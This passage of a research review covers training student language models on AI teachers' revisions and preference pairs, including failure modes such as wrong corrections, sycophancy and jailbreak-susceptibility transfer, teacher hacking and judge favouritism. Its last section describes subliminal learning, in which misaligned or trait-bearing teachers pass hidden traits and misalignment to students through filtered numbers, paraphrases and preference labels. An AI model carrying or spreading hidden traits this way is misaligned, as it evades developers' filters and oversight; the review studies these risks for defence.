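The 3B model was almost as accurate as Tülu, so that result alone isn't a strong test. The result with two weaker teachers is more convincing. These Qwen models, with 1.5 and 0.5 billion parameters, scored 66.2% and 39.2%, yet training Tülu to prefer the larger model's answers raised its score to 79.8%.

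A simpler experiment shows why imitation and preference training behave so differently. Before training, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct used an average of 5.9 bold section headings per answer. Imitating answers with three headings reduced the average to 4.4. Training with DPO to prefer three headings to two raised it to 81.1, and the model turned almost every word into a heading. Reversing the preference reduced the average to 1.1. Imitation gives the student a target of three headings, while the preference pair only teaches it whether more or fewer is better, so it can overshoot by a wide margin.

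The paper proves a version of the effect for a simple classifier. Each model is a direction in a space with many dimensions, and its accuracy depends on the angle between its direction and the correct one. Let $\alpha_0$, $\alpha_c$ and $\alpha_r$ be the cosines of this angle for the student, the better teacher and the worse teacher. Let $e_0$, $e_c$ and $e_r$ be the parts of their directions at right angles to the correct one, which represent their errors, with every direction scaled to length 1. Training moves the student towards the better teacher and away from the worse one. This initially helps if

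$$(\alpha_c - \alpha_r)(1-\alpha_0^2) - \alpha_0\langle e_0,\, e_c-e_r\rangle > 0$$

The first term is the useful difference between the teachers. It is positive whenever one teacher is better, even if both are worse than the student. The second term measures whether the difference between the teachers' errors resembles the student's errors. If it does, training would reinforce the student's errors.

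For a student with 80% accuracy and teachers with 70% and 60% accuracy, the cosines are about 0.81, 0.59 and 0.31, so the useful term is about 0.096. If the errors are unrelated and the space has 2,000 dimensions, the harmful term is typically about 0.013 in size, so the student improves. Language models are much more complicated than this example, and models trained on similar text may have related errors.

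Delta learning seems to improve the use of existing abilities more than it adds facts. With the Llama pair, Tülu's score rose from 31.2% to 40.9% on MATH, a set of harder mathematics problems, but only from 29.6% to 30.3% on PopQA, a test of facts that includes many obscure ones. Both Llama models scored lower than Tülu on PopQA, but the larger one scored higher on MATH, so some of the MATH improvement could have come from the content of its answers.

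The method also works on longer reasoning. *Decomposing the Delta* (2026) reports that a student got worse when trained to imitate a 7-billion-parameter model's reasoning, but improved when trained to prefer that reasoning to a 3-billion-parameter model's.

### When the difference teaches the wrong thing

Training a model to prefer better answers over worse ones doesn't always improve it. In *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, Tülu got worse when it was trained to prefer a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model's answers over those of the 32- or 14-billion-parameter version. All three Qwen models were stronger than Tülu, and both answers in each pair became less probable during training. The researchers suspect that Tülu was unlearning good behaviour. Training on revisions carries the same risk if the original draft is already good and the teacher improves it only slightly.

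*From "Weak" Signals to Strong Models* (2026) found another failure, in which training Qwen3-8B to prefer a 7-billion-parameter search model's answers over a 3-billion-parameter one's lowered its score on a question-answering test by 1.3 points. The paper also shows that model size can be an unreliable label for the better answer. Among reasoning pairs with exactly one correct answer, the larger model gave that answer in only about two-thirds.

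The student can also learn unwanted differences. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) measured how often different teachers agreed with users in a flattering way. The ratio between the two teachers' rates predicted how often the student agreed in this way after training. In the Tülu experiments, the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model was easier to trick into harmful answers than the 1.5-billion-parameter one. Training Tülu to prefer the larger Qwen model's answers lowered its average score for resisting these tricks from 90.1 to 74.7.

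### When no stronger teacher exists

Delta learning suggests that the strongest available model could still improve from preference pairs, if someone can reliably tell which text is better. *Olmo 3* (2025) applied delta learning to answers that no longer helped its model when it imitated them. It paired these answers with worse ones and trained the model on the pairs with DPO.

The better answers can even come from the student. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to prefer its own answers to those of a 3-billion-parameter model. Llama's average score over eight tests rose from 63.9 to 64.3. Training it to imitate its own answers instead lowered the score to 62.7. The gain is small enough to be due to chance, although reversing the pairs lowered the score to 63.2, as the paper's hypothesis predicts.

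For revisions, this means that a teacher only has to improve the particular draft, not write better than the student at its best. But if the teacher writes no better than the student's best, the BabyLM order, which starts with imitation, is risky because imitating the revisions could make the student worse before preference training begins. Using the revisions only in preference pairs would avoid this, but would lose imitation's protection against likelihood displacement.

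A student could also revise its own drafts, but the revisions might not be better. In Cupiał and colleagues' experiments, a model's own feedback often added little beyond what it gained by retrying. A developer would therefore need an independent check, such as running a program's tests or comparing a result with a known answer. They could also deliberately add errors to good text and be fairly sure that the original is better.

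It is less clear whether these gains continue as models get stronger. The largest student in the original experiments had 8 billion parameters. *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2026) presents a theory that doesn't depend on model size, but its experiments also stopped at 8 billion parameters.

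## How does AI feedback fail as a training signal?

AI feedback fails when training on it rewards something other than better text. In the restaurant example from D'Oosterlinck and colleagues, GPT-4 Turbo corrected the number of restaurants in Paris but also praised the city's "iconic status as a culinary capital". GPT-4 Turbo had been prompted to make the text clearer, more correct and more engaging, so it may have added the praise to be engaging.

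In a preference pair, both changes count as improvements. SimPO and imitation give every token of the revision the same weight, so the six words of praise together have at least six times the weight of the corrected number.

Researchers have found that revisions can contain wrong corrections, needless edits and changes of tone, and can reduce variety. The evidence that models favour related models comes from answers written from scratch and from rankings, and the evidence on over-optimisation comes mainly from training on token probabilities. Few of these studies trained a student on flawed revisions, so one has to infer the likely effects on a student from the training losses.

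### Wrong and missed corrections

A teacher can replace a right answer with a wrong one. In *Return or Revise?*, Kashani Motlagh, Gwinnup and colleagues (2026) counted how often Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the BabyLM teacher, did this when revising its own answers to factual questions. The model first answered from memory, then revised its answer after receiving five passages from Wikipedia. A larger Llama model graded both versions of 25,870 answers.

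Revision corrected 9.3 to 13.4% of the answers and made 3.1 to 3.3% wrong, depending on the search method that supplied the passages. In one case, the model had correctly named Anne Boleyn as Henry VIII's second wife, and the top passage confirmed it. The revision changed the answer to Anne of Cleves, whom the passage also mentions.

Of the revisions that changed whether an answer was right, 19 to 25% made a right answer wrong. A preference pair built from one of these would train a student to prefer the error. Errors would affect imitation training more, because 42 to 46% of the revised answers were wrong, mostly where the revision had failed to correct a wrong draft. A stronger teacher should do better than a model revising its own work, but it would still introduce some errors and leave others uncorrected.

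The best remedy is to grade the draft and the revision against a known answer and build training pairs only from revisions that correct a wrong draft. If no known answer is available, a developer can train a model to predict whether a revision will help. The predictor that Kashani Motlagh and colleagues trained accepted at least 94% of the revisions that corrected a wrong draft, but also 38 to 46% of the harmful ones. Using it raised accuracy by 1.1 to 1.3 points over always revising, more than a third of the gain possible from always choosing correctly between draft and revision.

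Teachers also overlook mistakes. *Multi-Dimensional Evaluation of LLMs for Grammatical Error Correction* (2026) lists how often three models corrected different types of error:

| Type of error | GPT-4o | Llama | DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spelling | 96.0% | 94.7% | 96.2% |
| Subject–verb agreement | 84.5% | 84.5% | 90.8% |
| Verb tense | 65.7% | 63.8% | 45.8% |
| Wrong verb | 48.2% | 47.9% | 26.9% |
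| Missing adverb | 37.9% | 20.7% | 37.9% |

The models did well where a rule determines the answer and poorly where the writer has to choose a word. Some of the apparent failures may be valid corrections that differ from the reference, since more than one verb is often acceptable, unlike with spelling.

If the stronger model misses a mistake, most of the harm occurs when the weaker model is trained to imitate the revision. In preference training, which compares the revision with the original, the mistake appears in both texts, so the training signals that raise and lower its probability roughly cancel.

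### Drafts that mislead the teacher

A capable teacher can perform worse when it sees the student's draft. *Revision or Re-Solving?* (Ning, Li and Yu, 2026) separated the value of a draft from the value of a stronger model's second attempt. The stronger model received the question alone, the question with a weaker model's draft, or the question with an empty placeholder in the same format.

On GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions, GPT-4o-mini answered 33.3% correctly. Gemini Flash scored 87.4% when it revised those answers and 89.9% when it saw only the questions. The difference between Gemini's two scores is not statistically significant, so seeing GPT-4o-mini's answers gave it no measurable benefit, and nearly all the apparent gain from revision came from Gemini solving the questions itself.

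Ning and colleagues tested two pairs of models on 1,054 programming problems. In both pairs, the stronger model wrote significantly better programs from an empty code outline than from the weaker model's attempt. They divided one pair's results by difficulty and found that the weaker model's drafts did more harm on harder problems. They suggest that a draft's function names and design choices confine the stronger model to a poor approach. When they reversed the roles, the stronger model's drafts helped the weaker one.

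A stronger model may find a longer draft harder to correct. In *Knowing When to Teach* (2026), a teacher model continued a student model's partial reasoning in several languages. The teacher recovered the right answer less often as the student's part grew longer.

A student that imitates revisions that patch a badly designed program would learn to write patched programs itself. A preference pair made from the draft and the revision would still favor the better program if the patched version works better than the draft. Running the revised program against tests catches failures, and a developer can replace a failed revision with a solution written from scratch. The new solution won't match the draft as closely, but that may matter little on hard programming problems.

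Where no tests exist, a separate model can check the revision, preferably one that has not seen the earlier drafts. *ProofCouncil* (2026) describes a system in which one model writes mathematical proofs and another criticises them. On one problem, a critic that had seen the earlier exchanges accepted an incomplete proof at seven different points, while a critic without that history rejected it each time. Critics still made mistakes. One accepted a proof that relied on an unsupported claim, and one kept rejecting a proof that human referees considered correct but in need of minor revisions.

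Written critiques need their own check because a teacher can comment on something that isn't in the problem. *Be My Tutor* (2026) calls this "feedback hallucination" and requires the teacher to name a technical concept from the question before writing the critique. If that concept doesn't appear in the question, the program discards the feedback. This check catches off-topic comments but doesn't detect errors in comments that are on topic.

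### Needless edits

Teachers often change text that was already correct. In *Edit-level Majority Voting Mitigates Over-Correction in LLM-based Grammatical Error Correction*, Goto, Sakai and Watanabe (2026) measured this in several models, including BabyLM's teacher, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They gave Llama four worked examples, told it to return only the corrected sentence, and compared its edits with human corrections.

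They also tested a remedy in which the model writes eight corrected versions of each sentence and a program keeps only the edits that appear in enough of them. They reasoned that a real mistake usually has one obvious correction, while optional changes vary from one attempt to the next. An edit had to appear in all eight versions for the web text and in six for the essays.

| Measure | Web text with few errors | Essays with more errors |
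|---|---|---|
| Edits that match a human correction, single attempt | 19.8% | 52.3% |
| Edits that match a human correction, after voting | 37.9% | 66.9% |
| Human corrections that the model also made, single attempt | 61.5% | 61.6% |
| Human corrections that the model also made, after voting | 33.1% | 51.5% |

On the web text, four out of five edits matched no human correction. Some were probably acceptable rewordings, but in a preference pair even these mark the student's original wording as wrong.

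In early rounds of BabyLM, the student's writing is full of mistakes, so most edits should be useful. As the student improves, needless edits should make up a growing share of what it learns from.

Voting removes more bad edits than good ones. For every 100 human corrections in the web text, the model's matching edits fell from about 62 to 33, while its other edits fell from about 249 to 54. This trade-off suits preference pairs better than imitation. SimPO can nearly eliminate an acceptable word that the teacher has replaced, while missed mistakes matter mainly in imitation. A developer could therefore train the student to imitate the teacher's ordinary revision and build the preference pair from the edits that survive the vote, though Goto and colleagues didn't train a student on either kind of revision. The main drawback is that the teacher has to write eight versions instead of one.

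Better examples in the prompt can reduce needless edits without losing as many corrections. *Encode Errors* (2026) retrieves examples with errors similar to those in the sentence. With this method, Llama-3.1-8B made 1,153 false corrections in Romanian, compared with 1,603 using the best alternative, and caught slightly more real errors. Running the model as an agent can also reduce needless edits. When *CLFEC* (2026) tested DeepSeek-V3.2 on error-free Chinese professional writing, this reduced its edits from 1.09 to 0.39 per 100 characters.

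Another approach is to stop the teacher from rewriting the whole text. *Reviser* (2026) trained small models as editors that write only the tokens that change. It compared them with models that rewrite everything, using SARI, which compares a model's changes with reference changes. On requests to remove biased wording, the 300-million-parameter editor scored 68.7 and the rewriter 57.2. Copying the input unchanged scored 69.1, so the editor beat the rewriter mainly by leaving text alone. But on grammar requests both models beat copying, so the editor still made useful corrections.

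### Lost content and changed meaning

Some edits damage the content as well as the wording. Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026), in *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, measured this with edits that can be undone. For example, a model splits an accounting ledger into separate files by type of expense, and then merges the files back in date order. A perfect model would return the original ledger, so any difference is damage. They tested 19 models on documents from 52 professions:

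| Model | Content intact after 2 edits | Content intact after 20 edits |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8% | 80.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 94.2% | 73.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | 94.3% | 71.5% |
| GPT-4o | 45.6% | 14.7% |

The top three were the best models of spring 2026, and newer ones probably lose less. GPT-4o was only 16 months older than GPT-5.4. But developers often choose a small or cheap teacher, and the weaker models lost far more. The weaker models mostly deleted content, whereas the strongest mostly left it in place with errors, and a reader would notice a missing paragraph more easily than a changed quantity.

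These tasks are harder than correcting a short passage. When Laban and colleagues shortened the documents to about 1,000 tokens, GPT-5.4 preserved 97.3% of the content after two edits. A BabyLM passage is even shorter, and the teacher revises each one only once.

Repeated revision, such as the four rounds per answer in Anthropic's *Constitutional AI*, carries more risk than a single revision, and each round helps less than the one before. When Cupiał and colleagues gave students up to ten attempts at a problem, the first round of feedback produced 31 to 58% of the total improvement, depending on the task. Revising each draft once therefore gives a developer much of the benefit and avoids most of the accumulated damage.

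A few large failures, steps that lost at least ten points, caused roughly 80% or more of the total damage. A filter that compares the names and numbers in the draft and the revision might catch many of these, though Laban and colleagues didn't test one. They did test tools for editing files and running code, and four models lost six points more on average with these tools than without them. Targeted editing therefore isn't automatically safer, and the *Reviser* models had the advantage of being trained specifically for it.

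A model asked to correct only a text's grammar can still change its meaning. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) asked three models to revise 86 student essays about self-driving cars. One student had written that "the perks do not outweigh the persistent cons". When asked for a grammar edit, Claude Haiku changed this to "the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits", which reverses the argument.

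The models also received an expert's comments on each essay's claims, evidence and language, so they may have changed some of the content in response. But those comments don't justify reversing an essay's conclusion.

When a stronger model's revision is fluent but false or contradictory, a student that imitates it learns to write that kind of sentence. If the revision is the preferred text in a preference pair, the student also learns that the original claim was worse. A fluency check can't detect the problem, so a filter has to compare the meaning of the revision with that of the original.

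### Length, formatting and confident tone

When Claude Haiku edited a student's essay, it dropped "perhaps" from the conclusion that "perhaps America is not ready for self-driving cars". This change matches a wider pattern in the essays. When told to make only minimal edits, the three models increased the number of adjectives by 40 to 87% and cut pronouns by 31 to 56%. The students' own revisions typically changed the frequency of each part of speech by less than 5%.

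When told only to improve the essay, the models also used more emotional words, both positive (by 37 to 54%) and negative (by 24 to 38%). Abdulhai and colleagues found that these changes were smaller when the models had the expert's comments. Specific instructions for each text seem to reduce a teacher's stylistic habits but don't remove them.

Training on revisions made the student's answers longer in the CLAIR experiment, which is the clearest evidence of this effect. SimPO's length normalisation doesn't prevent it, because if the teacher usually adds a closing summary, the student still learns that a text with a summary is better.

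AI judges can reward an answer's style and formatting separately from its content, and training a student on their rankings passes on that preference. *Preference Leakage* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025) measured how strongly judges favoured students that had learned from them. Qwen3-8B then rewrote the answers to remove distinctive style or formatting while keeping the content. For students of GPT-4o and Gemini, removing the style reduced the favouritism score from 17.5% to 9.0%, and removing the formatting reduced it to 9.8%. Changing individual words reduced it only to 11.2%.

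These habits do more harm when the student trains on preference pairs than when it imitates the teacher, because training on pairs can make the student show a habit more strongly than the teacher does. This happened with section headings in the delta learning experiments.

A developer can counter this by discarding revisions that are much longer than the draft, as D'Oosterlinck and colleagues did, and by removing words like "engagement" from the prompt. Voting should also remove stylistic changes that vary between attempts, but a habit that appears in all eight versions would remain. No direct test has measured how any of these steps affects the trained student's style. Rewriting both the draft and the revision in one neutral style would address the problem more directly, but the rewriting model could introduce its own habits or errors.

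### Favouritism towards related models

AI judges tend to prefer their own writing to that of other models. Li and colleagues found that this preference extends to student models trained on a judge's writing, an effect they call *preference leakage*. The student learns some of the judge's style, and the judge then scores the student's writing higher than its quality deserves.

In the main experiment, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama-3.3-70B each answered the same 30,000 prompts, and a separate copy of Mistral-7B learned to imitate each set of answers. Two of these teacher models then judged their students against each other. The leakage score measures how far each teacher's win rate for its own student exceeds the average of the two judges' win rates for that student, as a fraction of that average. If each teacher gives its own student 60% of the wins and the other judge gives that student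 40%, the average is 50% and the score is 10/50, or 20%.

For GPT-4o and Gemini, the scores depended on how the student was related to the judge:

| How the student learned | Leakage score |
|---|---|
| Imitating the judge's own answers | 23.6% |
| Imitating a model that had imitated the judge | 19.3–22.3% |
| Imitating a model from the same series as the judge | 8.9% |
| Imitating a model from another series by the same developer | 2.8% |
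| DPO on rankings by the judge | 5.2% |
| Seeing four of the judge's answers as examples, without training | −2.7% |

There was almost no leakage when GPT-4o and Llama judged each other's students, with a score of −0.1%. The effect was generally strongest for the smallest students, perhaps because they learn repeated surface features more easily than content. The judges couldn't reliably identify their own students' writing, so asking them whether they have a conflict of interest wouldn't solve the problem.

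Li and colleagues didn't test revisions. The teacher writes the revisions and the student imitates them, so the risk is probably closer to the risk from imitating answers than from learning from rankings. It should be lower when more of the student's own words remain in each revision.

Leakage affects the interpretation of some of the earlier comparisons. In the CLAIR experiment, GPT-4 Turbo was both the teacher and the judge on AlpacaEval 2, which should favour students trained on its text over students trained only on its rankings. Rankings still did better than revisions on that test, so their real advantage there may have been larger than measured. The main BabyLM scores don't have this problem because they come from known answers and human data instead of an AI judge.

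The simplest remedy is to evaluate the student with an unrelated judge or with tests that have known answers. If a related judge is unavoidable, its scores need calibration. Li and colleagues compared remedies on cases that humans had already judged. They measured the difference between how often the judge wrongly favoured the related student and how often it wrongly favoured the opponent. Calibration on a separate set of examples reduced this difference from 17.8 to 7.3. The difference was 18.3 after changing the prompt and 18.7 after paraphrasing the answers. The paraphrasing result casts doubt on rewriting as a remedy, although removing specific features of style had worked in the other test.

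Models are also more likely to accept wrong answers from models whose solutions resemble their own, according to *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025). A teacher from the same family as the student may therefore miss the mistakes they share, and a checker from the teacher's family may approve the teacher's flawed revisions. The paper recommends a checker whose solutions differ noticeably from those of the model it checks. In BabyLM, the student and Llama start out very different, but they may become more alike in later rounds if about half of the text the student imitates comes from Llama.

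### Teacher hacking and other over-optimisation

A teacher's writing only approximates good writing. If training continues long enough, the student may start to copy the teacher's faults as well as its strengths. *On Teacher Hacking in Language Model Distillation* (Tiapkin, Calandriello and colleagues, 2025) defines *teacher hacking* as a phase of training in which the student gets closer to the teacher but further from the real target.

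To observe this, the researchers used Flan-T5-XL, a three-billion-parameter model, as a measurable stand-in for perfect writing. They first trained an 800-million-parameter teacher and a 250-million-parameter student on a limited number of texts it generated. They then trained the student to match the teacher's token probabilities when summarising 200,000 news articles. Throughout training, they measured the student's distance from the teacher and from Flan-T5-XL on articles the student hadn't trained on.

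The student trained for 50 epochs on a fixed set of the teacher's summaries and kept getting closer to the teacher, but its distance from Flan-T5-XL fell at first and then rose. The student was still learning to match the teacher on new articles, so this isn't ordinary overfitting.

Three changes reduced or prevented the damage:

- **Fresh text:** Hacking didn't occur when the teacher or the student wrote new summaries for every pass.
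- **Fewer passes:** Quality remained stable when training lasted only one to three epochs.
- **More variety:** Hacking was weaker when the same number of summaries covered more articles, or when each article had two or three summaries instead of one.

The BabyLM student makes nine passes over each revision, which is more than the safe range in Tiapkin and colleagues' experiment but far fewer than 50. New passages in every round should help. The experiment also used token probabilities rather than written revisions or preference pairs.

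They also found a warning sign of hacking that doesn't require a perfect target. The student's distance from the teacher fell along a straight line on logarithmic axes with fresh text, but with fixed text it departed from that line when hacking began. Developers who can see only the teacher's text can't calculate this distance, but they could track the language-modelling loss on held-out revisions, which differs from one version of the distance only by a constant.

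Fresh text isn't always enough. *Gains and Collapse in On-Policy Distillation* (2026) studied on-policy distillation, in which the student's text is always new. One student's accuracy rose by 16.2 points, but in another setting, with Qwen3-4B, the student collapsed into a narrow set of faulty behaviours.

The collapsed student had still learned the teacher's preferences. The paper compared each student's scores on a fixed set of early answers, using the 10% the teacher preferred most and the 10% it preferred least. The gap between the two groups rose to 0.07 for the successful student and to about 26 for the collapsed one. Some of the answers the teacher preferred most were faulty.

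A teacher's probabilities can be a poor guide to quality, even in mathematics and other tasks with definite answers. *Distillation Traps and Guards* (2026) reports that on some tasks, teachers gave a wrong solution a higher probability than a correct one more than half the time. Doubling the teacher's size reduced this rate by only a few percentage points. Tiapkin and colleagues' teacher had learned directly from the model that defined the target, so it may have favored worse outputs less often.

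Training on written revisions avoids using these probabilities directly. But training on pairs of original and revised outputs can still make the student show the teacher's habits more strongly than the teacher does, especially with SimPO, which keeps increasing the gap between the two scores after the revision has beaten the original by the target margin.

BabyLM's repeated rounds offer some protection. If the student starts to overuse a phrase, the next round's drafts will contain it, and the teacher can remove it. The final SimPO stage has no such check, so the developer would need to score its checkpoints on an independent measure of quality and keep the best one.

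### Loss of variety

A teacher that revises everything can make all the texts more alike, even though each revision may be reasonable by itself. Abdulhai and colleagues measured this by converting each essay into a vector that represents its meaning. The vectors moved short distances in many directions when students revised their own essays, but when a model revised the same essays, they moved further and mostly in one direction, into a region that contained none of the human essays. This happened even when the model was told to make minimal edits or correct the grammar.

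The models also changed the essays' vocabulary. Abdulhai and colleagues compared word frequencies before and after revision, using a measure that is zero when the frequencies are identical. The students' own revisions mostly scored between 0.2 and 0.3. Claude Haiku, which changed the essays' meaning least of the three models, averaged 0.48 when asked for a general revision, and many of GPT-5-mini's revisions scored above 0.7. All the essays were about self-driving cars, so the size of the effect could differ for stories or conversations.

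A student can inherit this uniformity. *Who Taught You That?* (Wadhwa, Shaib et al., 2025) found that students trained on a teacher's text tended to use similar sequences of parts of speech to the teacher, such as an adjective followed by a noun. These patterns were more useful for identifying the teacher than shared phrases. Imitation would therefore pass on the teacher's most common sentence structures. Training on preference pairs could strengthen the effect, because the preferred texts all share one style, while the rejected texts have only the student's own style in common.

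Using several teachers may not help much. The three models in the essay experiment came from different companies, but their revisions all moved the essays in the same direction.

Mixing in human writing has better support, though the evidence is indirect. Li and colleagues replaced part of the teacher's text with human-written answers, and preference leakage fell in proportion to the amount replaced, which suggests that the student picked up less of the teacher's style. They found no clear threshold below which the leakage disappeared. BabyLM's description suggests that the student also learns to predict the first half of each passage, in which case its training already includes human writing.

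A teacher could also give advice instead of rewriting the text. In another experiment by Abdulhai and colleagues, 100 people wrote an essay on whether money leads to happiness, and 55 of them could use GPT-4o-mini. People who had the model write much of the text wrote very similar essays, while those who used it mainly for information or advice wrote essays about as varied as those of people without access to it. But small student models like BabyLM's usually can't act on advice, so it is more practical to limit how much of each draft the teacher may change.

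## Can revisions pass on a teacher's hidden traits?

Revisions might pass on a teacher's hidden traits, and the risk is greatest when the teacher and the student come from the same base model. A language model can pick up another model's preferences by training on its output, even if that output never mentions them. Researchers call this *subliminal learning* and have observed it with paraphrases and preference pairs, both of which resemble revisions. But nobody appears to have given a teacher a hidden trait, had it revise a student's drafts, and checked whether the student acquired the trait.

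### The owl experiment

Cloud and colleagues described the effect in *Subliminal Learning* (2025). They instructed a teacher to love owls and had it continue sequences of numbers, such as "796, 689, 494". They removed any output that referred to the trait, then trained a student on the rest. The student was a copy of the same model without the instruction. *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (Gisler, He and Qiu, 2026) reports that the student chose owls as its favourite animal 48 percentage points more often than the baseline.

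Harmful traits passed to students in the same way. Some teachers had been trained in a way that made them broadly *misaligned*, meaning they acted against human interests. Students trained on these teachers' number sequences became misaligned too, even after the researchers removed numbers with negative associations. Students trained on the teachers' written-out reasoning also became misaligned. According to IBM's *AI models are picking up hidden habits from each other*, students trained on similar reasoning from aligned teachers didn't become misaligned.

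The effect depended on the two models sharing an origin. *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur et al., 2026) notes that it fell almost to zero when a Qwen model trained on GPT-4o's output. Cloud told IBM that developers therefore need to worry about the effect in only a limited number of settings.

### Why shared starting weights matter

Cloud and colleagues also gave a theoretical argument, which a simplified version can illustrate. Suppose the teacher and the student both start with weights $\theta_0$, and the teacher acquires its trait through a small change $\delta$. For a given input, let $J$ be the matrix of derivatives of the model's output with respect to its weights. The teacher's output then differs from the student's by about $J\delta$. If the student takes one gradient step to shrink half the squared difference, with learning rate $\eta$, its weights change by

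$$\eta J^\top J\delta$$

The inner product of this change with the teacher's change is $\eta\lVert J\delta\rVert^2$, which can't be negative. So the student's step never points away from the teacher's, whatever the input, even a list of numbers. If $\delta$ was a gradient step that made the teacher more likely to express a preference for owls, the student's step will usually make the student slightly more likely to do so too.

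The argument assumes that the changes are small and that the student matches the teacher's outputs directly instead of learning from samples of its text. It fails if the models start from different weights, because the same weight can then have unrelated functions in each model.

Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, later found that an instruction to love cats acts like a *steering vector*, a direction that researchers add to a model's hidden states to change its behaviour. The instruction shifts the teacher's hidden states in roughly one direction, and the student learns a similar shift. When the team removed that direction from the teacher while it wrote numbers, almost none of the trait passed on. They suggest the effect rarely crosses between models because different models represent the same concept along different directions.

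Subliminal learning can also be fragile. Most experiments use LoRA, a method that freezes a model's weights and trains a small set of added ones. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found that the effect disappeared when they trained all the weights. The effect also depended on the prompt. Wolves appeared in 8.9% of one student's answers before training and 50.4% afterwards, but in only 12.9% when the researchers left out the system prompt used in training.

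*Subliminal learning happens at every rank* disputes the first finding. Training all the weights passed on a trait, but it took several hundred thousand number sequences or more, while small LoRA runs needed about 10,000. BabyLM's 20 rounds produce roughly 260,000 revisions, so the amount of data alone doesn't rule out the effect.

### Do traits survive in rewritten text?

Gisler and colleagues used GPT-4.1 nano as both teacher and student. They told the teacher to love an animal and had it paraphrase 1,000 sentences about other subjects, such as software updates. They kept only paraphrases that another model scored above 0.95 out of 1 for faithfulness, and removed any that contained words related to the animal. They then trained the student on 10,000 paraphrases.

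In a second test, the original sentences insulted the animal, for example by calling dolphins vicious bullies. The table shows how much more often students chose the animal than students of a neutral teacher did:

| Animal | Unrelated sentences | Insulting sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Dolphin | +19.1 points | +18.1 points |
| Eagle | +11.1 points | +12.8 points |
| Owl | +3.6 points (not significant) | Not tested |
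| Elephant | +2.6 points | Not tested |
| Wolf | +2.1 points | Not tested |

The wording must therefore have passed on the trait, since the meaning was either neutral or opposed to it. A filter that compares the meaning of a draft and its revision would miss the trait.

A misaligned teacher had a similar effect. In *Transmitting Misalignment with Subliminal Learning via Paraphrasing*, Bozoukov, Min and colleagues (2025) had a misaligned version of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct paraphrase existing answers to everyday requests. After they filtered the paraphrases and trained a student on them, the student's rate of misaligned answers rose from 0.32% to 5.50%. This is weaker evidence of a hidden signal, because the filtered text still averaged only about 80 out of 100 for alignment, so some of the harm may have been visible in it.

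In both studies, the teacher reworded text that the student hadn't written. Unlike a light revision, a paraphrase also replaces most of the wording.

### Do traits pass through preference pairs?

A teacher can pass on a trait without writing any of the training text. In *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels*, Magistrali, Berdoz and colleagues (2026) had Qwen2.5-7B write five number sequences for each prompt. A second copy, instructed to love an animal, judged them. The sequence whose probability the instruction raised most became the preferred one, and the sequence whose probability it raised least became the rejected one.

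The researchers trained one student on these choices and another on the same choices reversed. The table shows the difference between the two students' preference for the animal, in points:

| Animal | Imitating the preferred text | DPO | Imitation, then DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 1.2 | 13.3 | 6.6 |
| Lion | 2.3 | 13.2 | 12.1 |
| Panda | 1.4 | 1.4 | 4.5 |

DPO passed on the preference for cats and lions much more strongly than imitation did. Some of that difference may come from the amount of data, since DPO used up to 30,000 pairs and imitation used 10,000 texts. The results were weaker and inconsistent when the judge chose between two sequences by answering a question, which is how AI rankings usually work.

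A second round, using new sequences from the trained students, strengthened the effect of imitation but weakened the effect of DPO. It's therefore unclear whether a trait would build up over repeated rounds like BabyLM's.

*Subliminal learning happens at every rank* reports the closest test to training on revision pairs. It used DPO with the teacher's number sequences as the preferred text and the untrained base model's as the rejected text. The student acquired almost none of the teacher's trait from about 26,000 pairs, but acquired it at every LoRA rank from about 250,000. The teacher wrote its sequences from scratch, though, instead of editing the base model's.

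Aden-Ali, Golowich and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Effects in Your Data*, explain how a trait can hide in ordinary preference pairs. Let $s$ be an instruction that describes the trait. For a text $y$ that follows a prompt $x$, they measure how much the instruction raises the text's log-probability:

$$h(y) = \log P(y \mid x, s) - \log P(y \mid x)$$

A pair leans towards the trait if $h(y_w)$ is greater than $h(y_l)$. The lean is usually tiny and unrelated to the subject of the text, but thousands of pairs that lean the same way can add up. In one demonstration, a student started answering in Spanish after training on a selection of such pairs, although the dataset contained no Spanish.

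A teacher can pass on a trait even through scores. In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (Kim and Choi, 2026), a judge with a favourite animal scored words or numbers that a student invented. The student's preference moved towards that animal in 17 of 46 valid experiments. The shifts were small, often changing the relative probability of two animals' names by less than 10%, and many didn't change the student's answers.

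### Do traits cross between model families?

Cloud and colleagues' negative result doesn't hold everywhere. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, trained thousands of small students on number sequences from teachers that differed from them in various ways. They counted the runs in which the student's preference exceeded that of every control student:

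| Relation between teacher and student | Runs that beat every control | Median gain in those runs |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same architecture, different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Different size | 18% | 1.9 points |
| Different architecture | 14% | 2.5 points |

Luck accounts for some of these results, but not most. For different architectures, 774 runs beat the controls, and chance would rarely produce more than 229. So a trait can pass between unrelated models, though usually in a much weaker form.

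Preference training gave a less clear pattern. *Measuring subliminal trait transfer with confusion matrices* describes DPO between five versions of a 410-million-parameter model with different starting weights. Transfer was not clearly stronger when teacher and student shared starting weights. Instead, two of the five versions were good at both teaching and learning the trait. The experiment used only one trait, so the result may be specific to that trait.

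For natural language, the evidence conflicts. Bozoukov and colleagues saw only minimal transfer of misalignment between Llama and Qwen through paraphrases, and only with Qwen as the teacher. Kim and Choi detected none when the judge came from another family. But Aden-Ali and colleagues found that their selected preference pairs worked across families, and Draganov and colleagues found that freely written answers could also pass on favourable attitudes to a country or a public figure across families. A follow-up post, *Phantom transfer and the basic science of data poisoning*, acknowledges that the answers contained some references to their target, so the students may have learned partly from visible clues.

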